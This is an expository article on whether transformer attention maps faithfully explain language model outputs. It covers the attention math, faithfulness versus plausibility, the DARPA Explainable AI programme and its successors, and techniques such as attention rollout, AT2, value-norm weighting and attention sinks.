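# Attention maps as explanations of language model outputs, and the DARPA Explainable AI programme

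## What an attention map shows and what people take it to show

An attention map shows numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). To produce its next word, a transformer repeatedly mixes in information from the words before it, each time giving every earlier word a weight between 0 and 1. The map displays these weights, usually as shading on the words. People often take the darkest words to be the model's reason for its output. Researchers have argued about this interpretation since 2019, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes it as contested, partly because most early studies tested models that sort text into categories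 rather than generate it.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the programme's software toolkit. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme aimed to create AI systems whose models and decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust.

### How a transformer computes the weights

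A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and a stack of layers updates these vectors one layer at a time. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so only attention can move information from one token to another. Attention weights look informative because anything an earlier word contributes to a later one has to pass through attention in at least one layer.

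The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, units that each compute their own weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, whose entries come from training, and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it can draw on, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is a score. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

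$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q holds the queries, one row for each token that the head updates. K and V hold the keys and values, one row for each token that the head can draw on. The symbol ⊤ swaps K's rows and columns, so that the multiplication yields one score for every pair of tokens. The number d is the length of a query or key, 64 in the original model. Dot products tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would slow training, so they divided by √d. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. In models that generate text, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

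An attention map shows the softmax part of this formula. It omits V, which the weights multiply, and the token's own earlier vector, which the model adds back after each attention step. Each query head produces its own map. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers with 24 query heads each, so a single prompt produces 672 maps. Anyone who shows one shaded sentence has chosen one of these maps or averaged several.

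### A weight is not a contribution

Suppose a head updates one token by drawing on three others, A, B and C, whose scores after division by √d are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax exponentiates the scores to get e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, then divides each by their total, 11.11, to get the weights. To keep the arithmetic short, each token's value in this example is a single number.

| Token | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the result |
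|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 | about 7% |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 | about 82% |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | about 10% |

An attention map of this step would show A in the darkest shade, with almost three times the weight of B. But A supplies about 7% of the result, while B supplies about 82%. C also supplies more than A, though it would look nearly blank on the map.

Real values are vectors, which can point in different directions and partly cancel, so percentages like these are seldom available. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the closest equivalent, which is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector after the head's output matrix has been applied. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a widely used encoder (a model that reads a whole text at once and does not write any).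 The separator that marks the end of each passage received very large weights, as did full stops and commas, but their contributions were mostly small. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors, which kept the contributions small.

For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06), and the spread of vector lengths within a head was typically about 22% of the average. The thirtyfold gap between A and B in the example is therefore extreme for ordinary words, and removing separators and punctuation from a map will make it less misleading. The map can still mislead, because Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT gives common words shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its vector length), while the attention weights showed hardly any relation to rarity (0.06). BERT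 thus reduces the influence of frequent words through vector length, which an attention map does not display.

### Where the habit came from

Attention was introduced to fix a problem in machine translation. Earlier networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector of fixed length, and their translations got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, had the network compute a new weighted average over the English positions for every French word it produced, and plotted the weights as a grid of grey squares. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights jumped ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then moved back one word at a time. For the article in "l'homme" they fell on both "the" and "man", sensibly, since the French article depends on the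 noun. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that such plots show which source positions "were considered more important". They printed only four plots, but these were persuasive because anyone who knows both languages can check an alignment.

A year later Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, did the same for photographs. Their network wrote a caption word by word and spread its weights over a 14 by 14 grid of image regions. They enlarged and blurred the weights to display them as a bright patch on the photograph. They described this as "an extra layer of interpretability" and also used the maps to get an intuition for what had gone wrong in mistaken captions, such as "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, made a much stronger claim. Their model judged whether one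 sentence follows from another, and they inspected its weights and presented the results as demonstrating that it reasons over pairs of words and phrases.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to medicine more carefully in *RETAIN*, which predicted heart failure from the health records of about 264,000 patients. They used one set of attention weights over past visits and another over the contents of each visit. They warned that the visit weight alone tells a doctor which visit was influential "but not why". To calculate the contribution of each diagnosis or drug, they multiplied the weight by the numbers that represent the item and by those numbers' effect on the prediction. This is the calculation in the last column of the table above, applied to a real system. It was possible because they had deliberately kept the path from input to output simple.

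Attention maps spread more widely than the reservation about them. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that the transformer could have the "side benefit" of more interpretable models. In 2019, *Attention is not Explanation*, by Jain and Wallace, listed half a dozen papers that claimed attention provides interpretability, including earlier work by one of the two. Jain and Wallace argued that all these papers assumed that the words with high weights are responsible for the output, and that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this assumption.

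The translation and captioning networks also had only one attention step for each word they produced, and it was close to the output. Readers who interpret a transformer's attention the same way are interpreting hundreds of heads, most of them many layers away from the output.

### Where people meet attention maps now

Most attention maps today appear in tools for researchers. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, covers two of them: BertViz, which can show every layer and head on one screen, and exBERT, which adds a search for similar passages. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) reviews others, including VL-InterpreT, for models that take in both images and text. People who use these tools mostly know what a head is. For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues built an interface that they tested with doctors. It is a browser extension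 for Epistemonikos, a database of medical evidence, and it shades the words of an abstract next to the model's prediction of the study type. The shading comes from the last layer only, averaged over all its heads. Carvallo and colleagues say that a darker background marks a more important word, so the display already treats attention weight as importance before a doctor sees it. The five doctors in the study were not much impressed, and their ratings of the highlighted words peaked at around 3 out of 5.

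Technical writing is split in the same way, sometimes within a page. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) treats attention weights as a direct indication of what the model finds most important, then urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls them "a window into model reasoning", also with a warning. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), many people now treat attention as an aid to visualization rather than a definitive explanation. This is safer, but it leaves open what the visualization shows.

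### Three claims that one map can serve

Jain and Wallace print a film review that ends in disappointment ("what a waste of time"). Their classifier scores it 0.01, which means almost certainly negative, and the attention map highlights the word "waste". A reader might draw any of three conclusions from that map.

One is a claim about where information came from, namely that the attention step took most of its weighted average from the position of "waste". The map establishes this because it shows the weights the model used. But the vector at that position contains information about more than that word. In Jain and Wallace's classifier, a recurrent network, which processes text in sequence, has already blended each word with its neighbours before attention begins. In a transformer, every layer after the first works on vectors that carry content from other tokens. "It drew on this position"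 is therefore a weaker claim than "it used this word", and the three-token example shows that even the amount it drew is uncertain without the values.

Attention weights from a single run also cannot establish that the score would have been different without "waste", though someone might conclude this from the map. The model has not processed the text without that word. Saliency methods, which score how much each part of the input mattered, include two more direct measures. A leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one token is removed. A gradient score is the rate at which the output changes when the numbers that represent a token are slightly altered. Jain and Wallace grant that neither is enough to explain a model, but it is clear what each one measures, which makes them a fair check on an attention map.

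The most ambitious conclusion is that the model called the review negative because the writer thought the film a waste of time. To support this, one would need to know how the model interpreted the highlighted word and combined it with the rest of the sentence. A review that called the film "not a waste of time" might well produce a dark patch in the same place. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) defend a more modest use. They argue that attention scores provide *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that whether this is good enough depends on what one means by "explanation". This seems right, but it doesn't help a doctor or a loan applicant, who will usually assume they are looking at *the* explanation.

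### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the standard vocabulary for this problem. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing in it prompts the judge to doubt it.

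By this standard, the early evidence mostly showed that attention maps were plausible. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments agreed well with intuition, and Xu and colleagues said much the same of the image regions their model highlighted. Such agreement shows that a map looks the way a person would have drawn it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

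An explanation can also help users do better work without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this benefit as a separate property, utility, which researchers have to measure on its own.

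Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs from what the model did. They would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and set of inputs. An attention map might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

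## Deciding what the explanation is for: the DARPA programme's approach

How faithful an explanation has to be depends on who will use it and what they will do with it. It therefore helps to write down who the user is, what decision they have to make, and what question they need answered to make it before choosing a method. DARPA's Explainable AI programme is a good example because applicants had to describe the user decisions they meant to support before receiving funding.

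DARPA also defined explainable AI broadly. Gunning and Aha write that an explainable system can explain its rationale to a user, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. An attention map addresses only the rationale, because it comes from one run on one input, and nobody can learn a system's weaknesses from a single case.

### How DARPA set up the programme

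DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, and presented the plan to prospective applicants in August 2016. In the slides for that meeting, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) said he expected eight to twelve development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA funded eleven. Work began in May 2017 with an 18-month demonstration phase, followed by a 30-month evaluation phase that ended in 2021. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

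Each development team had to include specialists in machine learning and specialists in human-computer interaction. It had to deliver both an explainable model and an explanation interface, the part of the system that the user sees. This division is also useful for attention maps, because extracting weights from a model and displaying them as shaded words are separate tasks, and either can go wrong without the other. In the browser extension that Carvallo and colleagues tested with doctors, it was the interface that presented the weights as measures of importance.

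### Two users and six questions

Gunning's plan described two users. The first is an intelligence analyst searching a huge collection of video, images and text. The system recommends items, such as footage of two trucks being loaded, and the analyst decides which to pursue and which are false alarms. The second is an operator who sends autonomous vehicles, such as drones, on a series of missions. The system explains its behaviour in a review after each mission, and the operator decides which future tasks to delegate to it.

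The analyst and the operator need different explanations. The analyst judges one recommendation at a time and can check the evidence for it, for example by looking at the part of a video frame the system highlighted to see whether it contains trucks. The operator has to decide about missions that have not happened yet. An account of the last flight helps only if it shows how the system will act in other conditions, and a heat map of one moment in that flight would show very little about that.

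Gunning also listed six questions a user might ask an AI system. For each question, the table shows what it would take to answer it for a language model and what a single attention map would contribute.

| User's question | What an answer requires | What one attention map contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | The parts of the input, and the processing, that led to this output | The positions the model drew on, but not how much they mattered |
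| Why not something else? | A comparison between this output and an alternative | Nothing, because the weights are the same for both |
| When do you succeed? | Results on many inputs with known answers | Nothing |
| When do you fail? | The same results, broken down by type of input | At best a suspicion to test, such as reliance on an irrelevant word |
| When can I trust you? | A sign, visible at the time of use, that separates right outputs from wrong ones | Nothing, unless maps reliably differ between right and wrong outputs |
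| How do I correct an error? | A cause that somebody can change | A place to start looking |

The second row follows from the order in which a language model works. It computes its attention weights before it scores the candidates for the next word, and it uses the same weights for all of them. If a model reads a loan application and writes "reject", the attention map for that step is the same as if it had written "approve". Leave-one-out and gradient scores do not have this limitation, because one can calculate them for either word and compare the results.

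The question that matters most to the user is probably "When can I trust you?", which is not really a request for reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation, would let users answer it very well without giving any reasons. A user might have a perfectly faithful account of one decision and still have no idea whether to rely on the next.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to flag customer complaints that allege fraud. An employee who opens a flagged complaint has to decide whether to start an investigation, and wants to know why the model flagged it. An attention map that highlights a passage could help even if it were only moderately faithful, because the employee will read the passage and judge for themselves. Now suppose the bank's manager has to decide whether complaints that the same model doesn't flag can go unread. The manager needs to know when the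 model fails, which attention maps of individual complaints can't show. To find out, people would have to read a sample of the unflagged complaints and count the fraud allegations the model missed.

### Developers, end users and regulators

The programme aimed to serve end users, the people who depend on a system's output and have to manage it. By July 2021, Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguished end users from two other groups. Developers, who include both the engineers who build a system and the subject specialists who test it, need fine detail they can use to modify it. End users, such as soldiers, doctors and lawyers, need help with a decision and a way to justify it afterwards. Policymakers and regulators need to know whether the pattern of decisions is defensible and complies with the rules.

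Attention maps are more useful to some of these groups than to others. A developer can use a weak clue because they can test it with an experiment, and they lose little time if it is wrong. Most end users can't run experiments on the model, so someone has to test the map before they see it. A single map is nearly useless to a regulator. For example, a map of one refused loan cannot show whether the bank refuses one group of applicants more often than another.

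One of the programme's tools for developers, from Carnegie Mellon University, helps a person discover whether somebody has poisoned a classifier by tampering with its training so that a hidden trigger makes it give wrong answers. The tool generates altered images that suggest what the trigger might look like. These hints can be useful even when imperfect, because the person then tests them. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated systems.

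An explanation can also serve two groups at once. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explains its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing the doctor examples of what it has learned, chosen to teach a viewer why it reached that decision. Turek said developers could use it to verify the algorithm, and radiologists could use it to understand an individual diagnosis. But the two groups make different decisions, and evidence that the examples help a developer find faults would not show that they help a radiologist with a patient.

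### Three ways to make a system explainable

DARPA sorted the technical work into three strategies, which differ mainly in how much of the original model the builders change. The first, deep explanation, modifies a neural network, or adds a second one, to produce features or explanations that people can follow. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained additional networks to explain the original network's decisions. It also separated what it called reflexive explanations, which the system generates without regard to the reader, from rational ones, which the system selects using a model of the user's beliefs. An attention map is reflexive, since an engineer and a patient would get the same shading. However, a network added to explain another may learn to produce good explanations without learning to describe what the original network did.

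Builders who follow the interpretable models strategy start with a model whose structure a person can read. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas used tractable probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees, to recognize human activities in video and text, such as annotated cooking scenes. Its interface displayed the model's structure and let users debug it and suggest alternative explanations. Users can do far more with this than with a heat map, but the builders have to commit to an interpretable model before training, so the strategy is little help to someone who already has a large language model and wants to know why it produced a particular sentence.

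In model induction, researchers build a simpler model that behaves in approximately the same way as the original by experimenting on the original, which they leave unchanged. Charles River Analytics, a research company, searched a network's internal representation for concepts that users had defined. It then systematically included or removed those concepts, recorded the effect on the output, and built a causal model from the results. Software turned the causal model into a narrative for the user. The company demonstrated the approach on a pedestrian detector and on Amidar, an Atari game. The procedure resembles the leave-one-out score, but removes a concept instead of a word.

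Charles River's method looked inside the network, but model induction in its pure form needs only inputs and outputs. This matters for language models because many people can use them only through a company's website or programming interface, which usually doesn't provide attention weights.

### Heat maps in the funded systems

Several of the eleven teams used attention or heat maps, including three that worked only on the analyst's problem. Of the three, SRI International, a research institute, came closest to using attention as an explanation. Its system answered questions about images and films, and attention modules located the visual evidence for each answer. The interface displayed that evidence with a justification in words, a combination the team called a show-and-tell explanation. Gunning and Aha say initial studies found that users' performance improved substantially, but they give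 no figures.

Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, also built a system to answer questions about images, but made its heat map with gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which uses gradients to find the regions of an image that most affect the output. The team also matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could explain that an object is a bicycle because it has both. The system also showed similar cases from the training data and gave reasons for rejecting other answers. Those reasons address the question "Why not something else?", which the heat map doesn't answer.

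The Texas A&M University team tried to detect inaccurate information in news articles, social media posts and other data. A deep network made the predictions and a simpler model, trained to mimic it, supplied the explanations. The interface used heat maps and clusters of topics to show which features were predictive. The explanations are only as faithful as the simpler model's imitation of the network, and two models can agree on nearly every article while relying on different words.

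SRI's display came from attention, Raytheon BBN's from gradients, and Texas A&M's from a second model, though a user who saw all three might reasonably take them for the same thing. A legend that reads only "important" hides this difference, so anyone who produces a heat map should state on it what the colours measure. All three teams also gave the analyst something besides the heat map.

Some of the work on the operator's problem also involved such displays. For the Berkeley team's research on vehicle control, Gunning and Aha cite a 2017 paper by Kim and Canny on visualizing attention in self-driving cars. Oregon State University investigated whether saliency methods could help explain sequences of decisions in a strategy game. The Palo Alto Research Center, whose system controlled a simulated drone, divided the flight path into segments that could be explained one by one. A second interface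 let users assess the drone's competence and predict its performance on a mission, which is much closer to what an operator needs before delegating a task.

### How the plan changed

Gunning's original plan would have allowed direct comparison of the teams, because in the second phase they were all to work on common test problems defined by the evaluator. He asked applicants to avoid problems tailored to a single project, and to consider ones that might grow into an open international competition. Gunning and Aha later described evaluations on problems that the developers and the evaluator selected, and did not mention a common set. They also called the second phase "Government Evaluations", where the 2016 schedule had "Comparative Evaluations".

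The problems the teams chose for the first phase overlapped somewhat. Four teams worked on answering questions about images and three on the strategy game StarCraft II. But a score for explaining a self-driving car isn't meaningfully comparable with one for explaining a cooking video. The programme's results don't rank heat maps against examples or narratives, so anyone who wants to know whether heat maps work better will have to compare them on their own task.

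The psychology team's assignment also changed. In 2016 DARPA wanted a computational model of explanation, delivered as software, that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. In Gunning and Aha's schedule this had become a "theoretical model". Working software would have let developers compare two draft explanations without recruiting participants. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that automatic measurement would be convenient, but hold that researchers must judge an explanation by how it helps people, which requires experiments. The programme ran many such experiments, with about 12,700 participants by Turek's count.

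DARPA had also started by assuming that more accurate methods were generally harder to explain. Its slides included a graph of machine learning methods, with neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees at the opposite end. The graph was "notional" and did not plot measurements. By 2021 Turek could show a case in which explanation and accuracy had improved together, or at least in which a method developed for one had helped with the other.

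The Berkeley team developed Guided Zoom to tell apart very similar things, such as variants of the same aircraft. After a network makes a prediction, Guided Zoom uses an algorithm originally designed for explanation to find the evidence in the image for that prediction. It then compares this with the evidence the network acquired in training for the same class. If the two do not match, the method can correct the prediction. With ResNet-101, a standard image network, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds (about 15% fewer errors), from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

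This weakens the assumed trade-off but does not refute it. The 2016 graph compared opaque models with readable ones, whereas Guided Zoom keeps the opaque network and adds a check to it. The results don't show that a model simple enough for a person to read could match ResNet-101. They also don't show that anybody understood the network better, since no human user takes part in comparing the evidence. They do support a developer's use of saliency methods, in which a heat map that falls in the wrong place prompts a second look at the prediction.

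### After 2021

DARPA's plan required the teams to deliver software libraries and toolkits at the end, and the XAI Toolkit (XAITK) resulted. By then, interest in AI was shifting from the image classifiers and game-playing agents that most of the teams had studied to large language models. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan stated that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (reproduced in Insurance Journal, 2025). The Action Plan called for a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack.

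That programme is AI Forge, which DARPA and the US National Science Foundation launched in June 2026 with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The agenda recommends explanations tailored to specific user roles, which keeps the earlier idea of starting from the user, but it sets a higher standard of evidence. It criticizes many current methods for offering only correlational insight, such as "this feature mattered", and calls for tests that establish which internal mechanisms cause a decision.

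The agenda also warns that automatically generated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful and lead people to trust a system too much, and it calls for continuous verification to prevent this. For agents, which plan, use tools and update a memory over many steps, it shifts the question from why a model produced a token to why the system took a whole sequence of actions. A person reviewing an agent's work may need to find one bad decision among hundreds of steps before an attention map for any particular word becomes relevant.

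DARPA has returned to readable models in a separate programme, CLARA. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that the programme aims to integrate machine learning tightly with automated reasoning, so that logical proofs can back up a system's results. This approach is similar to the interpretable models strategy and has the same limitation for anyone who needs to explain an existing language model.

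AI Forge was still at an early stage in the second half of 2026. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprinted government release, put it at $40 million. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, reported in *AI Forge Research Forum* that the first call for proposals had closed by August. At that time its *About AI Forge* page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first call capped each project at $1.5 million, and new calls should follow about every six months. Projects run for 12 months, so the first are unlikely to finish before the second half of 2027.

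## Extracting an attention map from a language model

Each head has its own map. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it produces 1,024 maps for every token it generates. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that the largest model in the same family, Llama 3.1 405B, has 16,128 heads. Whoever produces the explanation must choose an output token, a layer and a head, or combine several. Each choice changes which words appear dark, so every map needs to be labelled with all of them.

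### Which output token

Each head computes one row of attention weights at each position. A model generates the word "reject" while processing the previous token, so the weights that fed into that output are in the previous token's row. The row labelled "reject" is easy to pick by mistake, but it comes from the next step, when the model is generating the token after "reject".

Even the correct row partly reflects the word just written. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and examined a step at which it had just written "a" and was about to write "student". Heads in the early layers gave most weight to "ein" ("a"), and heads in later layers to "Schüler" ("student"). The team then matched the German word with the highest weight at each step to an English word, and compared these pairs with reference alignments. In the best layer for each method, the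 error rate was 47.7% when they used the English word about to be written and 29.8% when they used the one just written.

The row for an answer also leaves out everything the model did before that step. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models 40 letters one at a time and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. When the models answered directly, the last few letters influenced the answer most. When they wrote out their reasoning first, all the letters influenced it about equally. But the attention weights behind the answer hardly changed, and remained concentrated on the first and last letters. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models had counted the letters while writing the reasoning, and the answer drew partly on the written counts. Someone who saw only the map for the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the middle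 of the sequence.

### Which layer

A weight on a position is a weight on a single word only in the first layer, because later layers work on vectors that already mix content from several tokens. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "loan" may hold information from most of the application, so a large weight there is weak evidence that the word "loan" itself mattered.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly attention weights lose their connection to the input words across layers. They trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets ..." should be singular or plural. To get a form of leave-one-out score, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed.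 The rank correlation between these scores and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, which is the layer used by the browser extension that Carvallo and colleagues showed to doctors.

This result doesn't justify using the first layer in every model. The model was tiny, and its task usually depends on one noun. In a model with 32 layers, the first layer's weights show only the information used before most of the computation. There may be no good default layer. In the translation model, attention weights paired with the word just written had an average error rate of 68.5% across the layers, more than twice that of the best layer. Kobayashi and colleagues could identify the best layer because they had reference alignments, which don't exist for loan decisions.

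### Which head

Heads in the same model can give very different maps of the same text. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards, then added a second sentence saying that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. For the second sentence, head 4 in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances in the report, while head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 gave high weights to seemingly unrelated passages. Averaging the weights across all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

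Among a thousand maps some will look sensible by chance, so choosing a head by eye, such as the one from layer 19, selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. It is safer to choose the heads on other inputs before looking at the case that needs explaining. Xue and colleagues did this when they selected heads that responded to the letters in one set of conversations and used them to analyse another. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports strong results from a single well-chosen head, though on a task where the answer appears word for word in the supplied text.

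A head can also give high weight to a relevant word without having much effect on the output. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes heads that give high weight to words that could resolve an ambiguous phrase. When the researchers set this weight to values between 0.01 and 0.99 in some of these heads, accuracy did not change significantly. They suspect that other heads supply the same information.

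### Combining heads

Averaging treats a head that tracks the relevant numbers and one that does almost nothing as equally informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a weighted sum instead. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head and scores a piece of the input as follows:

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here a is the attention weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to the piece s, averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence, and θ is the head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, they hid a random selection of input tokens from the model 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients that made the scores best predict those changes.

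This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one ordinary run. The scores predicted the effect of hiding text about as well as methods that repeat the hiding for every new example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which plain averaging performed badly. So attention weights can contain useful information about what influenced an answer, but finding out which heads have it required experiments on the model.

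### Attention rollout

AT2 still uses weights on positions, and does not trace what those positions contain. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout for this purpose. It follows the weights back through the layers to the input words. Rollout first averages the heads in each layer, which leaves one grid of weights per layer. Since a transformer adds each token's earlier vector back after attention, rollout then averages each grid with the identity matrix, a grid in which every token gives weight 1 to itself and 0 to the others. Finally, it multiplies the grids:

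$$R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1,\qquad A_\ell=0.5\,W_\ell+0.5\,I$$

W is the averaged attention in layer ℓ, I is the identity matrix and L is the number of layers. Each row of R gives the share of one final vector that rollout assigns to each input token.

A text of two tokens and a model of two layers can show how rollout works. The first token can attend only to itself. The second token gives the first a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the last, and gives itself the rest. A map of the last layer would therefore show 0.2 on the first token. Rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, which halves the second token's weights on the first to 0.3 and 0.1 and raises its weights on itself to 0.7 and 0.9. Content from the first token can reach the second token's final vector in two ways. It can arrive in the last layer, which contributes 0.1, or arrive in the first layer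 and be carried through the last, which contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Rollout adds the two and assigns 0.37 to the first token, almost twice what the last layer shows.

On the singular-or-plural task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the word-replacement scores from 0.29 to 0.71, which is only slightly better than the 0.69 that the first layer's weights reached without it. Rollout barely helped on DistilBERT, a small encoder that classified the sentiment of sentences, where it raised the correlation with gradient scores from 0.09 to 0.13.

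Rollout has a more serious problem with models that generate text. The first token draws only on itself, so it keeps any share that rollout assigns to it, while every other token loses some of its share at each layer. Suppose the second token gives the first a weight of 0.2 in each of 32 layers. After averaging with the identity, the second token keeps 0.9 of its own share per layer. Since 0.9 to the power of 32 is about 0.03, rollout assigns 97% of the second token's final vector to the first. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask, but they warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can draw on.

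*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on generative models and compared it with a new method that manipulates attention and records the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method. Like a plain attention map, rollout does not use the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

The calculation also assumes that attention and the token's earlier vector always contribute equally, and it omits the values and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention could pass information along, not of how the model's vectors change.

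### Weighting by the size of the value

Multiplying a weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, corrects the error in the three-token example, where the darkest token supplied little of the result. Their method also offers a better way to combine the heads of a layer:

$$c_{ij}=\Big\|\sum_{h}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,f^{h}(x_j)\Big\|$$

The contribution c of token j to token i is the length (written as double bars) of a sum of vectors, one from each head. Each vector is the attention weight α multiplied by f(x), the value after the head's output matrix. Because the vectors are summed before the length is taken, heads can cancel out. If two heads each give a word a weight of 0.5 but add equal and opposite vectors, the word's contribution is zero and this formula would leave it blank, even though an average of the attention maps would shade it at 0.5.

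In the translation experiment, the method lowered the best layer's error rate from 29.8% to 25.0% for the word just written, and from 47.7% to 41.4% for the word about to be written. Fast_align, an established program for aligning translations, had an error rate of 28.4%. The team also tried automatically picking the layer with the largest average contribution. This gave the best layer for the word just written, but a layer with an error rate of 83% for the word about to be written, which is usually the one that needs explaining.

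This correction applies to one layer at a time, so in late layers it still measures the contribution of a position rather than a word. It also requires the value vectors and output matrices, so saved attention weights alone are not enough to compute it.

### Attention sinks

Anyone who plots the attention of a current language model is likely to see one dark column at the first token and not much else. This token is an attention sink. It is often a marker that the software puts in front of every text, and it has no content of its own. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, report that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give it an average weight above 0.8:

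| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

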